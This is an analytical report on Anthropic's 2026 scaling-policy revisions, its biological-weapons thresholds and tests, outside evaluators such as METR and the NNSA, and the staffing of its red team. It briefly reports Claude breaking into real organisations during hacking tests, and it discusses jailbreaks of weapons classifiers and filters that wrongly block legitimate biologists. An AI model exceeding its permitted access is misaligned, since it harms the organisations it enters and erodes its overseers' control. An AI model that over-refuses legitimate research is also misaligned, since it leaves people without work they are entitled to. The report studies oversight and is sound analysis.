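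| Publish a Risk Report | Every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | For models that could help novices make known weapons | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | When the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk from rivals' models | The board and the Trust |
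| Delay development and release | Only for a model past the AI research threshold, in two competitive situations | Anthropic, using its own assessment of its rivals |

Anthropic must delay in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. Anthropic must then wait until its own are at least as good.

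No biology result can trigger either duty, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. News coverage made the remaining promise sound broader. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic wouldn't stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. That suggests Anthropic would have to stop if no competitor had, but the policy contains no such duty for biological dangers.

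The board can change any part of the policy without the Trust's consent if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change. Anthropic has to publish a change by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. One of those revisions gave the Trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report, so not all of them loosened the policy.

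Anthropic can also depart from the protections it described in a Risk Report without revising the policy. It must track and report the change, usually in the next report, and try hard to ensure that a lasting change doesn't significantly increase the risk.

### Known weapons and novel ones

The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, which covers helping novices with known weapons, is the old ASL-3 threshold with radiological and nuclear weapons removed. CB-2 covers novel weapons. It replaced CBRN-4, the threshold Anthropic had used to decide whether a model needed ASL-4, and its wording has changed more than CB-1's.

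| Version | Who the model would help | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (CBRN-4) | A moderately resourced state weapons programme | Bring it close to the level of a leading programme |
| February 2026 (CB-2) | For example, an expert-backed team with moderate resources | Significantly help it cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| Since May 2026 (CB-2) | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, for a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |

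The May revision made the threshold easier to reach by dropping the requirement that the weapon be far worse than COVID-19. But significant help is no longer enough, because the model must now replace an expert the team would otherwise have had to recruit. Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

The difference mattered within weeks. In its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't reached CB-2. Under the February wording, that acknowledgement would have met much of the definition, and the main remaining question would have been how much damage the weapon could do. This doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to clear the model. Replacing a scarce expert is a reasonable concern, and the revision also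 brought less destructive weapons into scope. But Anthropic reworded the threshold shortly before judging its strongest model against it, so it has to expect suspicion.

Testing for CB-2 is harder than testing for CB-1 because graders have no known correct answer to check the model's work against. They can compare instructions for a known weapon with established methods, but finding out whether a novel design works would require building it, which no one can responsibly do. Few people are qualified to assess a novel design on paper, and the most qualified are the specialists the model is supposed to replace.

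Testers also know less about the attackers. Many people have basic scientific training, so a company can recruit volunteers who resemble the novices it is worried about, but it can't recruit a state weapons team. In late 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of such attackers and of the abilities they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

### What the newer biology tests found

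The first serious doubts about the higher threshold came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic ran an uplift trial with experts instead of novices and found the model "meaningfully more helpful" than earlier ones. Participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors, but their remaining errors would still have made their protocols fail. Anthropic also had experts question the model about the ASL-4 risks, including in an exercise with CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

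Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 was below CBRN-4 but admitted that the case was "less clear" than it would have liked. It expected that a clear rule-out might soon be difficult or impossible. Six months earlier, doubt about the lower threshold had led it to put Opus 4 under ASL-3, but it didn't apply ASL-4 to Opus 4.5. Anthropic was more confident than it had been with Opus 4, though it also had no worked-out set of ASL-4 protections to apply.

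Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. It ran no uplift trial and had no experts question the model. The table shows the model's results on the older tests, which concern known weapons.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's mark for notable ability |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.802 | Above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.872 | Above 0.80 |
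| Virology Capabilities Test | 59% | 22.1% (expert average) |
| Designing DNA orders that work and escape screening | 7 of 10 pathogens | All 10 |

Opus 5 scored above the old rule-in mark of 0.80 on both virology tasks, which Opus 4 hadn't done. Anthropic now calls such a score "notable". It still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, but it treated Opus 5 as having reached the threshold, as it had with earlier models. It argued that the exact answer matters less when the protections are already in place.

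The DNA result is also a clear change since May 2025, when no model Anthropic tested could do both. Anthropic wasn't confident that differences between models on this test would carry over to real orders.

To test for novel weapons risk, Anthropic used two harmless design problems from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In the first, the model is given RNA sequences with scores but isn't told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Opus 5 did better than three-quarters of them at both prediction and design. In the second, the model has to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Opus 5, using only its own reasoning, did better at this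 than a basic use of a specialised protein model.

Dyno hasn't published the data for either problem, so Opus 5 can't have memorised the answers. However, Anthropic says the abilities they test are necessary for designing something novel, but not sufficient. High scores therefore don't show whether Opus 5 can do that, just as high scores on the novice tests in 2025 were inconclusive.

### How Anthropic cleared Opus 5

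Anthropic decided that Opus 5 was below CB-2 mainly because it judged the model weaker than Mythos 5, which it had already cleared. But Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on most of the automated tests and slightly beat it on some, though it did a little worse on the RNA problem when both models could study earlier attempts.

Anthropic based the judgement partly on a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 requested designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. In one run it gave up part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced nothing. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

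Three runs is a very small sample. If each run had a one-in-three chance of finishing, the Mythos 5 run would finish and both Opus 5 runs would fail about 15% of the time (⅓ × ⅔ × ⅔). The early version may also have differed from the one Anthropic released. The repeated self-checking is better evidence than the number of runs that finished, because it explains why the runs failed, and Anthropic also saw it elsewhere.

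Anthropic skipped the expensive human trials for Opus 5 because it didn't consider the model more dangerous than Mythos 5, so any error in its June judgement of Mythos 5 would carry over to Opus 5. In September it also classed Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic had warned in 2025 that a series of reassuring comparisons can lead a developer past a threshold.

### The filters and their cost

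By July 2026 Anthropic had also introduced classifiers for the most serious chemical weapons content, limited to material without legitimate uses. If a model reached CB-2, Anthropic would have to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request. It would also have to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them. Its recommendations for the industry go further and include security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves, but it hasn't promised to meet those unilaterally.

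Anthropic has also tried to make the filters harder to get past. One roadmap goal was to develop an internal method that would find as many jailbreaks of the weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early. The company compared an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the method could help against attackers who have more time and staff than a bounty hunter.

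Stricter filters also block more legitimate work, and this problem is likely to be worse for CB-2 than for CB-1. A novice has few innocent reasons to ask how to make a known weapon, but a skilled team working on something new asks the same questions as vaccine and gene-therapy researchers, as the grant applications in Anthropic's misuse report showed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people use a model for advanced biology and 100 of them want to make a weapon. A filter that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else would stop 90 attackers and 9,999 legitimate users. More than 99% of the people it blocked would be innocent. That might still be worth it to prevent a pandemic, but the blocked researchers would have a strong reason to use another company's model.

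Anthropic reports that Opus 5 refuses harmless requests at one of the lowest rates of its recent models. But that test covers Anthropic's whole usage policy, so it provides little evidence about how often virologists' harmless requests are refused. Exemptions from the filters help organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A figure for how often the filters block other biologists would make it much easier to judge how much they hinder legitimate work.

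### Did judgement replace commitment?

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other. He thanked the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep those promises. In a second post, he described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

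The timing supports the critics. In November 2025 Anthropic found it harder to rule out that a model had reached the higher biological threshold. Three months later it dropped the promise that would have required it to act on such doubt. It reworded the threshold in May and acknowledged in June that its strongest model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its protections or show that Mythos 5 was sufficiently far below the threshold. It is hard to see how it could have shown that, given what it had written about Opus 4.5.

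But Anthropic hasn't weakened its current protections. It still applies ASL-3 protections to models it treats as having reached CB-1, and it has added chemical filters and more thorough testing. The rule it gave up was about future models. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), some observers fear that risk could now rise gradually without any single event setting off an alarm.

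Anthropic's first defence is that it couldn't measure whether a model had crossed a fixed line, and its results support this. Opus 5 scored above the old mark on both virology tasks, but neither score shows that a novice could make a weapon. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, models from 2025 had made little clear difference. A fixed line is a poor basis for stopping work if a model can cross it without anyone knowing whether the model is dangerous.

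That is a good argument for changing the tests, but a weaker one for dropping the promise. The Opus 4 decision showed that the old policy could handle uncertainty by requiring stronger protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new policy by someone who developed the original idea with the nonprofit METR, explains that one aim was to force companies to build safeguards urgently. Anthropic counts that pressure among the old policy's successes and hopes the roadmaps will now provide it. But a goal that Anthropic sets, grades and can revise puts less pressure on the company than a rule that could hold up a release.

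Anthropic's second defence is that a pause by Anthropic alone wouldn't help. TuttoTech reported that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping while other laboratories continued could make the world less safe. The biology results don't show whether this is true, because they measure Claude and not the models an attacker could use instead. A pause would protect few people if a rival's model offers the same help with weaker safeguards, but it could protect many if Mythos 5 is well ahead in biology. Anthropic must analyse its competitors in a Risk Report only if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and uses the comparison to justify going ahead.

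Anthropic slowed its training and release of new models in November 2026. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy just before its stock-market listing. The report came amid criticism of the race to build AI that can improve itself, so the trigger was probably the speed of AI research, not biology. On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also delayed the start of its next training run from November to January and moved technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei said the training delay was proactive, not a response to a particular danger.

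The pause weakens the claim that Anthropic would never stop unless its competitors did. At least for short pauses, it also weakens Anthropic's own argument that a careful company can't afford to stop, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. But the pause is only six weeks, and Amodei said the delays were costly. Anthropic will also decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume releases.

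## Who outside Anthropic takes part in the testing, and how independent is it?

Anthropic itself decides whether to release a model, but outsiders do much of the testing that informs that decision. Government bodies test Claude directly. Contractors and academics write, run or mark other tests for Anthropic. Since 2025, the nonprofit METR has also reviewed some of Anthropic's reasoning, a role closer to auditing than testing.

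The table lists the main testing partners. Anthropic has said little about payment, so that column is partly inference.

| Partner | What it does | Who probably pays | Access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Tests nuclear and radiological knowledge | US government | Claude in a classified setting | Almost no results |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Test models before release | Their governments | Unreleased models | Some AISI reports, and Anthropic's summaries |
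| Deloitte, Signature Science and Faculty | Write, run or mark biology tests | Anthropic | Varies; Deloitte's specialists used a model without safeguards | Scores in system cards |
| SecureBio | Builds biology tests and does narrow reviews | Unclear | Varies | Scores on its tests; reviews only with Anthropic's permission |
| Irregular | Builds and runs hacking tests | Anthropic | Models under test | Its own articles, and scores in system cards |
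| Carnegie Mellon University | Builds simulated networks with Anthropic's researchers | Unclear | Joint research | A research paper |

None of these partners appears to have a veto. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model, so a partner can delay a release only by finding something that worries those two. This probably happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic held back for ten days over a trial that contractors had helped to run.

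### Why the government does the nuclear tests

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has had a formal partnership with Anthropic since February 2024. Its own staff question Claude, using methods they adapted from Anthropic's work on other weapons. According to the Claude Opus 4 system card, they share only high-level results with Anthropic.

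The main reason for this arrangement is secrecy. Whoever marks a test has to know the right answers, and many of the answers about nuclear weapons are classified. A company that wrote its own test would have to collect those secrets, which would itself be dangerous. Anthropic called such assessments "challenging for a private company acting alone" in a press release quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). In biology, by contrast, much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers, and private firms employ people who can judge an answer.

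The disadvantage is that Anthropic can't easily check the NNSA's work. Because it sees only high-level results, Anthropic may not be able to tell whether the agency got Claude's best performance. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune profile of the Frontier Red Team, reported that the models could not reveal sensitive nuclear information, but the public has to trust the agency and the company on this.

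The NNSA doesn't sell AI models, but it may want to use them. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partnership was also looking for safe ways to use Claude in top-secret environments. Anthropic's current policy no longer has a nuclear threshold that a worrying result could cross.

### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, built with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic had already started using it on conversations with Claude, and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

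The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs to base the classifier on. To protect users' privacy, the developers tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, and the agency checked whether it had labeled them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier was 96% accurate, catching 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons with no false alarms, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse*.

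These figures are weaker evidence about false alarms than they seem. If they all come from the same test, every mistake was a missed weapons prompt. The classifier missed 5.2% of the weapons prompts, which was about 4% of all prompts. So roughly three-quarters of the prompts (4 ÷ 5.2) must have been about weapons, leaving only about 70 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 70.

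FedScoop noted that the system could flag innocent conversations. Most users are students, engineers and curious people, so even a low rate of false alarms could affect many of them. Anthropic said early data suggested that the system worked well in real use.

### Government testing before a release

CAISI and AISI test Claude under voluntary agreements. Their results contributed to the choice of safety level for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

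AISI gives the public the stronger check because it publishes some of its own findings. These supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's hacking ability but were less reassuring than Anthropic's own findings about whether warnings would stop Mythos 5.

Neither body's agreement with Anthropic appears to let it stop a release. When the US government forced the suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export controls.

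Anthropic had clashed with the US Department of War that February over how the military could use Claude. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's public stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future". British testing continued, with AISI examining Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in July. It is unclear whether the dispute affected work with CAISI or the NNSA. But the dispute did show a weakness of voluntary testing, which depends on the company and the government staying on good terms.

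### Contractors and co-authors

Deloitte, an outside contractor, graded the novices' plans in the weapons trials, but Anthropic controlled what the results were used for, since it chose the thresholds and wrote the system cards. Deloitte later revised its marking rubric. The change may well have been an improvement, but outsiders couldn't check because Anthropic published neither version.

Partners' work is easier to check when they publish their own results. Irregular and Anthropic counted Claude Opus 4's hacking challenges differently, and readers know this only because both companies published their totals.

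Irregular still has reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Goldman that the Frontier Red Team was "one of the most unique groups in the industry". His firm had tested both Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, so he was well placed to compare the companies' teams, but he also had a business interest in praising Anthropic's. The arrangement also created risks, as Claude's break-ins during Irregular's challenges showed.

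Carnegie Mellon is more a collaborator than an outside checker. Keane Lucas of the Frontier Red Team has a doctorate from the university and co-wrote the paper on Incalmo, the software layer that made models much better at attacking networks. Other researchers can examine the paper's methods, but that is not the same protection as having an independent author.

### A red team in the policy division

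In September 2025, Goldman reported that the Frontier Red Team had about 15 researchers and belonged to Anthropic's policy division, led by co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. Similar groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were closer to technical security and research. The Frontier Red Team had explicit instructions to publicise its findings.

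Clark called placing the team under policy "a very intentional decision" because he wanted its evidence to guide public debate as well as the company's choices. Jen Weedon, who studies the red teaming of AI systems at Columbia University, said that a red team's place in an organisation shapes its incentives. She thought the placement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington, but also showed "how security and safety talk doubles as strategy".

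Her point applies wherever the team is placed within the company. If it reported to the executives responsible for shipping models, it might feel pressure to clear a model on time. Reporting to policy gives it less reason to play down an alarming result, but more reason to choose tests that will interest lawmakers and reporters. That bias is less dangerous for the public, though it could still mislead people about which risks matter most.

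### Do alarming findings serve the company?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has accused Amodei of using fear of AI to win regulations that would favour Anthropic over its rivals. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". Security researcher Daniel Card dismissed Anthropic's account of the AI-run espionage campaign in 2025 as marketing, according to Ferra.ru's *Эксперты усомнились в заявлениях Anthropic об автоматизации кибератак их ИИ*. Schneier later said much the same about Project Glasswing.

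The work may be good for Anthropic's business. Clark told Goldman he expected it to lead to "a far larger market for AI systems", though he said the main purpose was to learn about safety. Wendy Anderson, a former Department of Defense official, said a reputation for safety helps determine which companies get the most valuable government work.

The main reply is that acting on the findings has hurt Anthropic's competitive position. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's biology filters were so strict that biologists joked about them and competitors advertised their own models as more permissive. He also said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, and probably gave up much of its lead by waiting. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had hurt Anthropic a lot, but thought other considerations had forced it to make several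 of them.

These costs make it hard to believe that the warnings are only marketing, but they don't show that each warning is accurate, because a company can spend money to prevent a danger it sincerely overestimates.

Publishing also exposes Anthropic to criticism that less open companies avoid. Ho and Berg could question the upper limit in the weapons trial only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and Garrity could find faults in the vulnerability ledger because it was public.

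Outside tests are a better guide to the accuracy of Anthropic's claims than its motives are. In hacking, AISI's results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large step forward. In biology, the best laboratory trial found that 2025 models gave at most modest help, and outsiders can't check much of Anthropic's other evidence. It is therefore harder to dismiss the suspicion that Anthropic is exaggerating in biology than in hacking.

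Publicity can also make a finding sound more certain than it is. Goldman's profile said the ASL-3 label meant that Claude Opus 4 significantly improves a user's ability to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule this out.

### How the findings reach lawmakers

Graham testified at a US House hearing in December 2025. According to the CV he submitted, he frequently briefs allied governments and major news organisations, and built and directed a team of 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors. He can give lawmakers first-hand knowledge of the tests, but he works for the company that sells the model. Few lawmakers could tell from testimony alone how much a result depended on a private rubric or on nine volunteers.

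Anthropic has also told Congress that a problem was less serious than its own later analysis found. After Claude broke into real organisations during tests, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from that claim. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of criticisms of the company, and Amodei agreed that it "could have been handled better", according to Mowshowitz's summary.

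Calvin also objected to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He said it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Huang complained that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its rivals, while Calvin thought the rules it wanted would be too easy on AI companies, including Anthropic. Amodei pointed to Anthropic's support for California's AI law, SB 53, which he said the company had wanted to be stronger. Anthropic's lobbying record doesn't clearly support either accusation, but Congress has good reason to want evidence from people who don't work for an AI company.

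### METR's reviews

METR is in a better position than a contractor to criticise Anthropic. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It still needs those companies' cooperation to study anything that isn't public.

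Anthropic has gradually let METR see more. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions so METR could judge whether the missing passages mattered. This was more access than METR had been given in any earlier evaluation. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. In early 2026, Anthropic joined Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot study of AI agents working inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the redactions in that report removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the full report noted otherwise.

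METR has used this access to disagree with Anthropic. After critically reviewing the February Risk Report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This suggests that outside criticism can change what the company publishes, even after a model's release.

In October METR examined the August Risk Report's section on misalignment. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. The criticism matters more than the agreement, because Anthropic will use its methods again on more capable models, for which the risk may no longer be low.

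METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed showed the value and limits of inside access. After seeing the public and private versions of the August Risk Report, METR said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reported. Readers couldn't have discovered that from the public version alone. But METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions forced the public to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

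Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, according to ETV Bharat. Both reasons are plausible, but the second is better, because slowing a dangerous race benefits everyone, while protecting a commercial advantage mainly benefits Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell which reason applied to which passage.

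Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't used its power to request an outside review of the August report, and thought the Trust should do so next time.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal powers, Anthropic's evaluators have only the powers the company agrees to give them.

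The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty had previously helped build computational biology tests for Claude. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fee, but it would still have a partnership to protect if it found something damaging.

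Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that METR had begun work under similar arrangements. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Anthropic has sorted its evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*:

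| Tier | Access | Can it publish without Anthropic's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (so far only METR) | Close to an employee's | Yes, with limited redactions |
| Middle | More information than the lowest tier | Yes |
| Lowest (includes SecureBio) | Enough for narrow reviews | No |

Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can describe what kind of information was removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms should prevent redactions as broad as those in the November study, which METR carried out under a separate agreement. It will be unclear how broadly Anthropic interprets "architecture" until a passage is disputed.

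The independence of outside testing is less protected in biology. METR's reviews have concentrated on misalignment and automated research, while SecureBio, the biology specialist, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Some secrecy is necessary when a finding could help someone make a weapon, but this requirement lets Anthropic block embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones. A right to remove only dangerous details would protect the public without letting Anthropic block the whole review.

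Security specialists disagreed about how much six people could do. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who said that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Six evaluators would be a substantial check on a group the size of the Frontier Red Team, but they are far too few to follow all of Anthropic's training, security and deployment, so what they choose to examine will matter a great deal.

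OpenAI had promised to match the commitment, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that they had less access than an employee.

That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that US law require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits. Such a law could stop a company from withdrawing access after an unwelcome report, and could require the same access at companies that never volunteered it. Until one passes, the six METR employees working inside Anthropic are there at the company's invitation.

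## Did capability testing compete with alignment research for people and resources?

Capability testing probably took few people and little money from alignment research. The Frontier Red Team was small, and much of its work needed specialists an alignment team would be unlikely to hire. Testing more likely competed for time in the weeks before a launch and for the attention of Anthropic's leaders.

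### What would count as competition

Capability testing and alignment research could compete for staff, computing time, access to unreleased models and the attention of the company's leaders.

Capability testing and alignment research draw on overlapping groups of candidates. Someone who can build software around a language model and design a careful experiment could work on either. But according to Goldman, the Frontier Red Team also included a bioengineering expert and three physicists, and Graham said the skill he most wanted was "craftiness". A physicist might otherwise have studied how Claude works internally, though a specialist in biological weapons probably wouldn't have.

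The standard tests need little computing time. Running all 58 of Claude Opus 4's hacking challenges 30 times each would have cost about $2,600 at the CyberGym price of about $45 for 30 attempts. Searching real software for flaws and training a special version of a model to bring out its full ability both cost more, but neither is likely to use much of a leading laboratory's computing budget.

The Frontier Red Team and alignment researchers can test an unreleased model at the same time, so one team's tests needn't keep the other from using it. But both have limited time and must meet the same release deadline. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that its findings came from a year of work across four model releases, an average of one every three months. If each release had occupied the whole red team for a month, releases would have taken up a third of the team's year.

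Attention is the hardest of the four to expand. Anthropic can hire more researchers, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have to make the final decision on every important model. Time spent on a disputed weapons trial leaves them less time for evidence about the model's aims.

Headcounts alone couldn't prove that capability testing had displaced alignment research. Suppose a laboratory goes from 10 testers to 20 in a year while its number of alignment researchers stays at 40. The new testers may have taken posts that would otherwise have gone to alignment. Or the laboratory may have tried to hire more alignment researchers and found nobody good enough, or never planned to hire any. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need hiring plans, refused requests for computing time, or an account from somebody who had to drop a project. The six METR employees now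 working inside Anthropic may be able to see such records.

### How big was the team?

In December 2024, Schechner reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the Frontier Red Team had grown to 11 people. By September 2025 it had about 15, according to both Graham's CV and Goldman.

Anthropic as a whole grew much faster than the team. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to stock-market filing figures reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The team therefore made up about 1.2% of the staff at the end of 2024. If the company grew at a steady rate between those dates, it had about 1,800 employees in September 2025, and the team's share had fallen to about 0.8%.

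A net gain of about four people in nine months can't have taken many hires from alignment research. It could still have mattered if those four were unusually good candidates whom alignment teams also wanted, because a few strong researchers can make a large difference to a young field.

The count of 15 also leaves out many of the people who did the testing. Deloitte's specialists, SecureBio's staff and the novices in the planning trials did much of the biology work, and few of them would otherwise have done alignment research. Safeguards now appears to run the biology tests, so a headcount for that team would combine people who measure the danger with people who build filters against it.

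Some alignment researchers worked on the tests too, when the Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4. This is the most direct overlap between the two kinds of work, since reviewing weapons results took time away from testing Anthropic's alignment methods. But the team also checked whether the company was reading its own evidence correctly, which is close to the team's original purpose.

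A full comparison would need headcounts for alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and Safeguards on the same dates. Company-wide growth can't replace these figures, because most new employees may have gone into sales or product work.

In July 2026 Anthropic's website listed 50 posts by its alignment researchers, 38 by the Frontier Red Team and 35 by the interpretability team. Alignment and interpretability together had more than twice as many posts as the red team, so testing evidently hadn't displaced alignment from the company's published research. But post counts are a rough measure of output, because a post may report anything from two weeks to two years of work. The red team may also have published more per person than the others, since its job includes publicity.

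The team's place in the policy division may have reduced any competition. In March 2026 it became one of three teams in a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). If each division had its own hiring budget, a red-team hire wouldn't have come directly out of the alignment researchers' budget. Testers and alignment researchers may compete more directly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where similar teams are organizationally closer to research, though a team's position in the organization doesn't show how many people it has.

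### What testing gave in return

Money probably was not the limiting resource, at least recently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the company's filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Even the laboratory trial with 153 novices cost only $1.9 million, and one of its funders, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio, would probably not have given its share to alignment research instead.

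The tests took few resources, but the protections they led to took many more. By Anthropic's own broad count, 5.2% of its employees worked on the security standard it adopted with Claude Opus 4. Even at the company's size five months earlier, that would be about 50 people, more than three times the size of the Frontier Red Team. The weapons classifiers took additional work. In a reply that Mowshowitz published in full, Amodei described "months of effort" to improve them and gave the worrying results of the uplift trials as one reason for keeping them strict.

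Whether this spending reduced alignment research depends on what those employees would have done instead. An engineer who controls access to Claude's weights might otherwise have protected customers' data, and is unlikely to have done alignment research. Stronger security also helps alignment, because a thief could retrain a stolen model. The answer is less clear for the classifiers, because the people who train them have skills that alignment teams also want.

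The deadlines helped testing have this effect. A company has to decide what a result means before a launch, and Anthropic's policy had attached a consequence to the result. An alignment finding with no threshold attached can be interesting without changing anything. The biology results led Anthropic to prepare stricter protections early, which is a good reason to fund tests even if a test alone makes nobody safer.

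Governments can also use the results, more easily in hacking, where they can check them, than in biology, where the results are still ambiguous. Clark told Goldman that Anthropic's forecast to the White House of "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027" came directly from the kinds of test the Frontier Red Team was running. He trusted the results partly because the team had never published the tests, so models couldn't have learned the answers. Alignment researchers need forecasts like this as much as politicians do, because a three-year project is a poor choice if the models it is meant to control will arrive in one year.

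### What testing may have cost

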